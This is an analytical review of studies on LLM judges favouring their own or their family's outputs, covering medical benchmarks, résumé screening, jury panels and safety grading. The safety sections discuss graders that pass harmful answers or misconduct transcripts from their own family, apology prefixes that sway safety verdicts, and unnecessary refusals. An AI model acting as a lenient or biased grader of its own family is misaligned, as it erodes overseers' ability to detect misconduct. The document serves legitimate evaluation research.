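Pombal and colleagues had twelve models answer the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench and judge one another's answers against its 48,562 yes-or-no criteria. They used the majority vote of five judges as the reference verdict. These judges were the largest model from each family, except that GPT-oss-120B replaced GPT-5. The large models they checked scored between 0.61 and 0.68 on HealthBench's own test for judges (balanced F1, where 1 is perfect), so a majority vote among such models cannot be assumed correct.

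They again used the overestimation ratio, in which 1 means no self-preference. They also calculated how far each judge shifts its own overall score. If a judge scores all twelve models 3 points above the reference on average, and itself 8 points above, the shift is 5 points. These are the results for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Own failures credited | Unrelated models' failures credited | Ratio | Shift in own score (out of 100) |
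|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +10.90 |
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +4.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.0% | 31.1% | 0.80 | +2.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | +1.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −0.19 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 | −1.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.7% | 38.7% | 1.03 | −2.07 |

Pombal and colleagues see a clear pattern of judges overrating themselves, but it comes mostly from the two largest of the twelve shifts. Five of the shifts are negative, and the median is only about half a point.

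Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, but it is a poor judge of other models too. It overrated Gemma 3 12B by 8.5 points and underrated GPT-5, the best model in the study, by 12.5. Four judges from other families also overrated Gemma 3 4B's answers, by 3 to 5 points. Weak judges seem to score good and bad answers too similarly, which helps any weak model, including themselves.

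GPT-5's shift matters more, because 4.6 points could decide a ranking of leading models and GPT-5 is a plausible choice of judge. Undeserved credit doesn't easily explain the shift. GPT-5 wrongly credited 998 of its own failures, slightly fewer than its average of about 1,075 for each unrelated model, because it had fewer failures to credit. It disagreed with the reference on 14% of all verdicts. Undeserved credit accounts for only about 2 percentage points of that, and the rest are cases where GPT-5 denied credit that the reference gave. It therefore probably gained mostly by denying itself credit less often than it denied other models, though these counts ignore the weights HealthBench gives its criteria. This could happen because GPT-5 is a strict judge and writes to its own standard, or because it judges familiar text more leniently.

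Counts also explain why Llama 4 Scout has a ratio below 1 but a positive shift. It credited a smaller share of its own failures than of unrelated models' failures, but it failed so many criteria that it still credited more of its own (6,330) than its average for an unrelated model (about 5,530).

Several checks support the result for GPT-5. When the researchers rebuilt the reference without any OpenAI model, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67. When they compared GPT-5 only with the two unrelated models of similar quality, the ratio fell to 1.38. On criteria that both GPT-5 and one other strong model failed, the ratio was between 1.30 and 1.46, depending on the other model. Those ratios are far below the 5 to 12 found for GPT-5 in the same check on code, but they are much more precise because each is based on more than 7,000 criteria.

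The Llama judges' severity towards their own answers is also hard to dismiss. Leaving Llama out of the reference made almost no difference. The Llama models' answers had the lowest scores of the twelve, so their faults may have been easier to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues compared answers that all twelve judges had found about equally hard to judge, Maverick's ratio was still between 0.58 and 0.83 in the four largest groups. Any general preference for familiar text would have to be weak or absent in these models.

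Perplexity matching provides little evidence on HealthBench. The nine open judges showed almost no average excess before or after matching, and GPT-5's perplexities are unavailable because the model is closed. Familiarity could therefore explain all, some or none of GPT-5's 4.6-point excess.

### The criteria that judges misapply to themselves

If judges favour their own text because of its wording, this bias should be largest on criteria about wording. Pombal and colleagues tested this with a regression on 211,872 verdicts from 400 of the conversations. For each type of criterion, the regression estimates how much the odds of undeserved credit change when a judge grades its own answer, after accounting for that type's general effect on those odds. HealthBench labels criteria by theme, such as global health, and by the aspect of the answer they assess, such as accuracy.

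| Type of criterion | Extra odds of undeserved credit for own answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communication (theme) | 6.53 times | 1.13 to 37.7 |
| Emergency referrals (theme) | 2.15 times | 1.18 to 3.92 |
| Global health (theme) | 2.14 times | 1.11 to 4.13 |
| Complex responses (theme) | 1.51 times | 1.12 to 2.04 |
| Criteria that describe a fault | 1.08 times | 1.01 to 1.16 |
| Communication quality (aspect) | 0.97 times | 0.83 to 1.13 |
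| Instruction-following (aspect) | 0.95 times | 0.80 to 1.12 |

The estimate for the communication theme is large but too imprecise to be of much use. If a judge would otherwise give itself undeserved credit 20% of the time, odds 6.53 times as high would raise that to 62%, but the interval runs from 22% to 90%. The estimate for criteria that describe a fault is much more precise, and would raise the same 20% to about 21%.

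Communication quality is the type of criterion most relevant to the familiarity explanation, and judges show no more self-preference on it than on accuracy. This is modest evidence against the idea that judges favour their own responses because of their prose. However, the regression pools judges that favour themselves with judges that do the opposite, so averaging could hide a strong effect in GPT-5. It also tests thirteen types of criterion at once, and its method tends to produce intervals that are slightly too narrow.

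### Eight judges rank doctors' questions

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares judges with one another instead of with a panel's verdict. It used 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service. Eight models from 2026, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then saw all eight answers together, without names and in random order. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness, then ranked them from best to worst.

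The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, holds the answer fixed and changes the judge.

$$\text{Answer Rank Bias} = \text{average rank from the seven outside judges} - \text{rank from its own judge}$$

If a judge ranks its own answer second and outside judges rank it fourth on average, the bias is 2 places. The average bias was 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges had a positive bias. The ranks in this table are derived from the published biases and how often each judge ranked its own answer above a rival's.

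| Judge | Its average rank for its own answer | Outside judges' average rank for that answer | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

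The rank outside judges give a model's answers limits how large its bias can be, so the biases don't show which model favours itself most. Outside judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its bias could hardly have exceeded 1, and it came very close to that limit. GPT-5.6 Sol had much more room to rank its own answers above where outside judges placed them.

Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the correct ranking is unknown. But any correct ranking of the eight answers uses each place from 1 to 8 once, so the places add up to 36. The ranks that the eight judges gave their own answers add up to only about 27.5. Whichever answers were best, the judges therefore placed their own about 8.5 places too high in total, an average of just over one place each. This is strong evidence that the judges overrated themselves on average, but it doesn't show which of them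 did so, or whether they were repeating their own medical mistakes when grading.

On the rubric, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the rivals. It probably scores all answers harshly, which wouldn't affect their ranks.

The bias does not seem to arise from the five criteria happening to suit each judge's style. On a random 100 questions, the researchers removed the criteria and asked only for a ranking by overall quality. The average bias was practically unchanged at 1.26 places, and seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own answers. The exception was Qwen 3.8 27B, with a bias of 0.16 places (interval −0.04 to 0.35). The researchers conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. This conclusion is too strong, because they removed five broad criteria but did not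 test specific ones like HealthBench's.

On 200 questions, the researchers also showed the judges which model had written each answer. The bias fell from 1.24 places to 1.15, a small but statistically significant change, so judges evidently don't need a name to favour their own text. Chae and colleagues found that labels changed scores considerably, but their label explicitly identified a text as the judge's own. A judge that reads "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not know that this is its own name, particularly if its training data predates the name.

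### How much of the bias extends to the family

Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers say they can't separate a judge's preference for its own answer from its preference for its sibling's, because the 1.27 averages the two. But the 1.27 and the 1.22 together allow a rough estimate of each. Let $x$ be how many places a judge raises its own answer, and $s$ how many places it raises its sibling's, both compared with judges from other families. One of the seven other judges behind the 1.22 is the sibling, so the two figures give two equations in $x$ and $s$.

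$$\frac{x+s}{2} = 1.27 \qquad\qquad x - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22$$

This works out to about 1.4 places for the judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's. If both published averages cover the same answers, judges treated a sibling's answer almost as well as their own.

This fits familiarity better than strict self-recognition. But sibling models probably share training that teaches them what a good medical answer contains, such as how many caveats to give or which guidelines to cite. The study didn't measure perplexity, so its results could reflect either familiarity or shared standards.

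Length doesn't explain the bias either. Judges ranked an answer about 1.3 places higher for each doubling of its length, but showed less self-preference on answers longer than usual for the model.

In a second experiment, the same models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient. The judges saw the first two, four, six or eight turns. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half as large as on the single questions, and showed no clear trend as the conversations got longer. Win rates were again a poor measure of bias. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own conversation above 72.6% of rivals after two turns and 29.9% after eight, because its conversations fell from best to worst in the overall ranking. Its Answer Rank Bias stayed positive throughout.

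### Résumés

Employers who screen applicants with a language model may be grading text that the same model wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied this using 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. Nine models from 2024 or earlier each read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger candidate.

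Xu and colleagues report self-preference as the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the other one. GPT-4o had the highest score after adjustment, 82%, which means it would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The five large models with the strongest preferences scored between 67% and 82%. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, scored 28% and 11.6%, and Llama 3.2 1B had no clear preference.

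The adjustment is a regression that controls for length, vocabulary, tone, grammatical style and how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. It has the same overlap problem as perplexity matching. Before adjustment, the largest preference was 98%, which means the human summary won only about 22 of 2,245 pairs. With so few human wins, and with model-written summaries so similar in style, a regression can hardly separate the effect of authorship on the judge's choice from the effect of style.

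The summaries also differ in content. In the study's example, the applicant's summary mentions a friendly attitude and has a stray space in the middle of "analytical". GPT-4o's version mentions a degree, fluency in two languages and experience as a teacher and nursing aide, all taken from the rest of the résumé. Xu and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because both summaries describe the same person. But the judge was given only the summaries, and GPT-4o's gave good grounds for rating the candidate higher.

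In a better test, the models were asked to improve the wording of the human summary without changing the facts. The preference weakened but still exceeded 90% for some models. Missing facts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the new wording may have been clearer.

Eighteen paid annotators compared 30 pairs of summaries each, with three annotators for each match-up. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summary over the human one, even where annotators preferred the human one. The judges therefore favoured model-written text more than people did, but this may not be because they had written it themselves. The study didn't report whether they favoured other models' summaries over human ones just as strongly.

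Comparisons between models suggest that LLM judges might favour their own text. Before adjustment, GPT-4o preferred its own summaries to Llama's by 45 percentage points, but preferred DeepSeek's to its own by 39. Llama showed almost no preference between its own summaries and either of the other models', while DeepSeek preferred its own to both. After adjustment, only DeepSeek showed consistent self-preference, by 12 points against GPT-4o and 15.5 against Llama. When the models revised summaries instead of writing new ones, those figures were 23.2 and 8.5. Measured against human ratings, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant. For Llama against GPT-4o, the estimate was 13 points, with an interval from −22 to 47.

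Xu and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, but a judge's own summary is almost certainly more predictable to it than an applicant's unpolished prose. The preference for model-written text could therefore come from familiarity, or it could come from better writing. Both explanations work even if the judge doesn't recognise its own work, and both fit GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek's summaries better than self-recognition does.

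The study also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool held five candidates, each entered twice, once with the human summary and once with the judge's own. The judge picked four of the ten entries. Depending on the occupation, entries with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting. If the 60% is a relative increase, about 2.5 of the four places went to entries with the judge's summary, compared with 2 in an even split. If it is a difference in percentage points, which is how the study uses "more likely" elsewhere, those entries got more than three places. The simulation didn't include applicants who polished their summaries with a different model, and they might have done just as well.

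### Mixed panels as a remedy

All three studies recommend using several judges, and Xu and colleagues tested this. They had each large model vote with Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. Self-preference against human summaries fell from 82% to 30% for GPT-4o, from 79% to 23% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 72% to 29% for DeepSeek.

Most of this improvement probably comes from adding noise. If the two small models voted by coin toss, they would outvote the large model a quarter of the time. This would halve any preference, including a justified one for a better résumé, so 82% would fall to 41%, 79% to 39.5% and 72% to 36%. The real panel reduced the preference only somewhat more than this, and Llama 3.2 1B had shown no preference between the summaries. Telling the judges to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text requires no extra models, and it reduced Llama's figure from 79% to 30%, though GPT-4o's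 fell only to 61% and DeepSeek's to 60%.

Panels of capable judges do better, at least on code. When Pombal and colleagues had five large judges vote, the overestimation ratio for GPT-5's programs fell by almost four-fifths, and the ratios for three other panel members also fell significantly. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant. They couldn't run this test on HealthBench because a similar panel served as the reference there, so the best evidence for panels comes from tasks with checkable answers.

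They attribute the benefit mainly to including accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, to mixing families. Their analysis covers 2,497 possible committees, but it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, so it doesn't measure the effect of voting. More accurate members were also associated with higher rather than lower ratios.

Judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits what a panel can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

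$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1+8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best member. A developer choosing a judge for open-ended questions doesn't have such answers, so a panel may still be the safer choice. Repeating one judge's vote helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B had an accuracy of 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

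Neither of these studies measured self-preference. Shared errors are less damaging when a panel is used to correct for self-preference, because five judges can outvote one that favours its own answer even if their opinions aren't independent, provided the other four don't favour that answer too. They may favour it if they all favour the same chatbot style.

Even a broad panel should leave out each model's vote on its own text. When all eight judges ranked the medical answers, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth, with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without each model's ranking of its own answers, Sol's average would be about 4.7 and Sonnet's about 4.5, so they would swap places. Judges favour text from sibling models almost as much as their own, so it makes sense to exclude votes from the whole family.

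Excluding judges itself affects results. *Who Judges Matters*, which used open-ended chat prompts, found that removing one family from its balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family. The balanced panel was not a reliable standard of quality either. It matched the human verdict on 57.1% of the pairs where the annotators agreed, compared with 42.1% for always guessing the most common verdict.

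Excluding judges from grading their own family's answers also means that different answers face different judges. If OpenAI's judges score more harshly than others and never grade OpenAI's answers, those answers gain an advantage unrelated to their quality. In pairwise comparison, a judge can skip every pair that includes its family's text, so both answers in a pair always face the same judges. With direct scores, researchers have to adjust for each judge's severity before comparing answers.

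## Evidence from safety grading

A safety grader may have to decide whether an answer would help someone do harm, whether a model was right to refuse a request, or whether a long transcript of a model's actions shows misconduct. Some refusals are mistakes. If a parent asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, refusing withholds a useful warning, and a grader that approves every refusal will misjudge this case.

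Refusals tend to be formulaic, so a judge with safety training may find them highly predictable and approve them too readily. A judge that favours familiar text might also pass a harmful answer because it is fluent and conventional. Both are hypotheses, because no published study appears to have compared safety verdicts on texts matched for perplexity. The existing evidence concerns either specific phrases or favouritism towards a judge's own model family.

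### Apologies and fake sources

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether superficial phrases change safety verdicts. Specialist safety annotators wrote 576 prompts on misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. Various models answered the prompts, giving 2,303 pairs of answers. Three people judged which answer in each pair was safer, and eleven models from 2023 and 2024 then judged the same pairs.

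The researchers added an apology to the start of each answer, in which the chatbot said it couldn't respond, and left the rest unchanged. One answer, for example, apologised and then gave the ten tweets the prompt had asked for, claiming that chemtrails are real. Each judge compared every answer with and without the apology, and the correct verdict was a tie. In a more realistic test, the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured how much its win rate against another model changed.

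| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic version | Change in win rate from apologising | Effect of answer order on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

All figures are in percentage points, and a negative number in the last column means the judge favoured the second answer. Both researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Command models.

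GPT-4 Turbo's 97 shows that its preference was consistent, but not that it was strong, because a judge that favours apologies even slightly will always pick the apologetic answer when two answers are otherwise identical. The change in win rate is a better measure of strength, and 15 points is still enough to reorder a ranking.

A preference for apologies can also look like self-preference. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers with a rival's, and 60% of its answers contain an apology but only 20% of the rival's do. If the effect is proportional to the gap in apology rates, this 40-point gap would raise GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by about 6 percentage points. Any other model that apologised as often would get the same benefit.

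Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant didn't measure perplexity, and adding an apology doesn't necessarily lower it. For example, a 100-token answer with an average surprisal of 1 nat per token has a perplexity of 2.72. A stock apology of 12 tokens at 0.3 nats each adds 3.6 nats. But a harmful answer is unlikely to follow a refusal, which might add another 8 nats where the answer begins. The total is then 111.6 nats over 112 tokens, a perplexity of 2.71. The judge could therefore favour the version with the apology even though it is hardly more predictable overall. Researchers could check this by measuring the perplexity of both versions with an open judge such as Llama 3 70B.

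Broader measures of style may miss a feature like this. *Who Judges Matters* found that the similarity of two texts' embeddings didn't predict its judges' preferences, but notes that this measure doesn't capture surface features such as hedging.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also attached fake sources to answers. About half the judges clearly rated those versions as less safe, and none clearly favoured them. The researchers leave the reason open, but the judges may have been right, because adding "According to Wikipedia and academic research" to a false claim about chemtrails makes it more convincing and so arguably more harmful.

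In another test, Command R rewrote answers to make them longer without changing their meaning. Command R was also one of the judges, so this was a small test of self-preference. It favoured its own longer versions by 8 points, while the nine judges from other developers disfavoured them by about 9 points on average. This is at most a hint of self-preference, because Llama 3 70B also favoured the longer versions by 8 points, and in the more realistic test they changed win rates by less than 2.5 points for every judge.

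The judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs overall, and on fewer than 60% of the pairs about self-harm. Even high agreement wouldn't show that a judge's verdicts are based on harm. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of safe and harmful answers, and 80% of the safe ones but 10% of the harmful ones contain an apology. A judge that classifies answers only by whether they contain an apology would get 85% of them right.

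Combining judges helped only partly. The best jury was Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which the researchers chose partly because their biases might cancel out. Claude and Llama favoured opposite positions in a pair, but both favoured apologies, so a majority vote couldn't remove that preference. The researchers suggest asking narrower questions instead, such as whether an answer contains misinformation. This might reduce the effect of apologies, but Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even with specific yes-or-no criteria.

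### Developers' checks on their own graders

Developers often use their own models to grade the safety of their other models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it a conflict of interest for a model to grade safety-filtered versions of itself or of a closely related model. A few published checks offer evidence on whether this changes the results.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool in which one model, the auditor, tests a target model in a simulated scenario. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or trying to avoid being shut down. Five models served as both auditors and judges in a trial with 14 targets and 111 scenarios. Each target produced 555 transcripts and received 2,775 scores on each dimension.

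GPT-5 rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, while its scores for other targets were closer to theirs. Every judge scored the same transcripts, so differences in the targets' behaviour can't explain this. Anthropic describes the evidence of family preference as slight. The judge o4-mini also gave low misalignment scores, but it did so for transcripts in general, which isn't evidence of family preference.

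GPT-5's leniency could come from familiarity, or from OpenAI training its models to follow similar standards of conduct. "Misaligned behaviour" is a deliberately broad category, and Anthropic expects reasonable people to define it differently. Measuring perplexity would be complicated because a transcript contains the auditor's messages as well as the target's, and each judge model was also the auditor in one-fifth of the transcripts it scored. To test familiarity with the target, researchers would have to average perplexity over the target's tokens alone.

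The main results average all five judges, which reduces the effect of one judge's bias but doesn't remove it. If GPT-5 lowered the scores of models in its own family by 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale, their average scores would fall by 0.02. Even a shift that small could matter, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best safety profile.

Anthropic's researchers later released a second tool, which measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. To check the tool's judges, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models (*Bloom*, 2025). Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75). The researchers had refined the judging prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably gave the models an advantage.

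A high rank correlation doesn't rule out leniency. Bloom usually counts a behaviour as present when the judge scores the transcript 7 or more out of 10. Suppose 10% of a model's transcripts deserve exactly 7, and the judge takes a point off every score. The reported rate of the behaviour falls by 10 percentage points, but the rank correlation across all the model's transcripts doesn't change. This matters because Opus 4.1 judged all 16 models in Bloom's published benchmarks, including Claude models.

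One of those benchmarks, "self-preferential bias", tests whether the target favours itself, rather than whether the judge is lenient. For example, the target might have to choose the best of several equally good research abstracts, one of them labelled as its own. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it reasoned for longer, because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

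The judge in this benchmark also has access to the target model's name, so it can detect when that name matches its own. Chae and colleagues found that judges gave a text a higher score when it was labelled as their own, but they tested creative selections and research proposals rather than misconduct.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a different kind of grading. Claude graded whether models responded even-handedly to opposing political requests, and GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Tone may have influenced those ratings, though the graders may also have applied different standards of even-handedness.

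### Comparing judges on child safety and counselling

*Who Judges Matters* showed that comparing a judge's verdicts on its own family with its verdicts on other families confuses bias with quality. The same problem affects *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that combines three judges' scores. *CAREBench* checked whether each judge reported a lower failure rate for its own family than for others, and found no strong pattern except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. Gemini was also the least stable judge and agreed least with human annotators.

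This check could miss a real bias. Suppose a judge's own family fails 20% of the time and the other families 15%. If the judge grades the other families correctly but passes a quarter of its own family's failures, both measured failure rates will be 15% and the judge will look impartial.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) tested chatbots in the role of mental-health counsellor. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each of their turns was harmful, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then judged the same turns. The researchers reasoned that if GPT-4o-mini favoured its own family, the two judges would agree more about OpenAI's models. The judges agreed on slightly fewer of GPT-3.5's turns (60.3%) than of Gemini 2.5's (61.9%).

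But self-preference could just as easily reduce agreement. If GPT-4o-mini marks harmful GPT-3.5 turns as safe and Gemini doesn't, the two judges will disagree more about GPT-3.5. Comparing how often each judge marked each counsellor's turns as harmful would show whether either judge was unusually lenient towards its own family. Agreement was also statistically indistinguishable from 50% for five of the eight counsellors, so it is doubtful that both judges were measuring harm well.

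### Missed emergency referrals

Some criteria in HealthBench, a medical chat benchmark, concern emergency referrals. If the judge gives credit to an answer that fails to send a user with alarming symptoms to hospital, the mistake hides a safety failure.

Using a regression, Pombal and colleagues estimated that the extra odds of a judge wrongly crediting its own answer were 2.15 times as high on these criteria as on criteria without a theme. A judge that would otherwise wrongly credit 10% of its own failures would then wrongly credit about 19%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 30%.

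The estimate is about 2.5 standard deviations from zero on the scale the regression uses. That would be fairly convincing for a single planned test, but with 13 types of criterion tested, a standard correction would require about 2.9.

The reference verdict also came from models rather than doctors, and a judge may miss the same emergency when it answers and when it grades. Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar perplexity across the whole benchmark but not within this theme. The result is therefore partial evidence that judges overrate their own answers on a safety question, but it doesn't show that the wording causes this.

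### Crossing harm with perplexity

A direct test would have the judge grade harmful and harmless answers, each at both low and high perplexity under that judge. In an invented example, the judge marks these shares of the answers as safe.

| | Low perplexity | High perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 95% | 80% |
| Harmful answers | 20% | 10% |

The judge is more likely to mark a low-perplexity answer as safe, whether or not it is harmful. Given 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers at each perplexity level, it passes 20 harmful answers and rejects 5 harmless ones at low perplexity, compared with 10 and 20 at high perplexity. It therefore grades 175 of the 200 low-perplexity answers correctly and 170 of the 200 high-perplexity ones. Low perplexity mainly makes this judge more lenient and has little effect on how well it tells harmful answers from harmless ones.

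Leniency toward low-perplexity text can look like self-preference. Suppose a judge passes 20% of harmful answers with low perplexity and 10% of other harmful answers, whichever model wrote them. If 80% of the judge's own harmful answers have low perplexity, compared with 30% of other models', it will pass 18% of its own and 13% of the others.

The test needs human labels of harm in all four groups, because the bias may not show in the overall rates. If 80% of low-perplexity answers and 30% of high-perplexity answers are harmless, this judge will mark 80% of the first group and 31% of the second as safe. A perfect judge would mark 80% and 30%, so without labels the two judges would look almost identical.

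A panel of models can't safely replace the human labels. If the panel also labels as harmless the 20 fluent, harmful answers that the judge passes, the judge will appear to catch every harmful answer at low perplexity. Human labels also contain errors, so several people should label each answer. If 10 of the 100 low-perplexity answers labelled harmful were really harmless, the judge would pass about 28 of the 100 instead of 20, which would exaggerate the effect of familiarity.

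Refusals complicate the comparison between low- and high-perplexity answers. A safety-trained judge may assign very low perplexity to refusals of dangerous requests, so the harmless, low-perplexity group could consist mostly of refusals, while the harmless, high-perplexity group might contain mostly ordinary answers. A difference in how the judge grades the two groups could then reflect a preference for refusals rather than for familiar text. Researchers would need to include similar shares of refusals at both levels of perplexity or analyse compliant answers separately. They would also need to label whether each refusal was appropriate, since an unnecessary refusal may be harmless but still wrong.

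Researchers could try to fill the groups by rewriting answers, but this may change how harmful they are. One of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's longer versions changed "clear" evidence for chemtrails to "irrefutable" evidence. An answer that urges someone to stop taking prescribed medicine may also become more persuasive, and so more dangerous, in clearer prose. The added harm might then lower a judge's safety score while the more familiar wording raises it, and the two effects could cancel out. Human raters would therefore have to relabel every version without knowing which was the original, and researchers could keep only the pairs the raters considered equally harmful.
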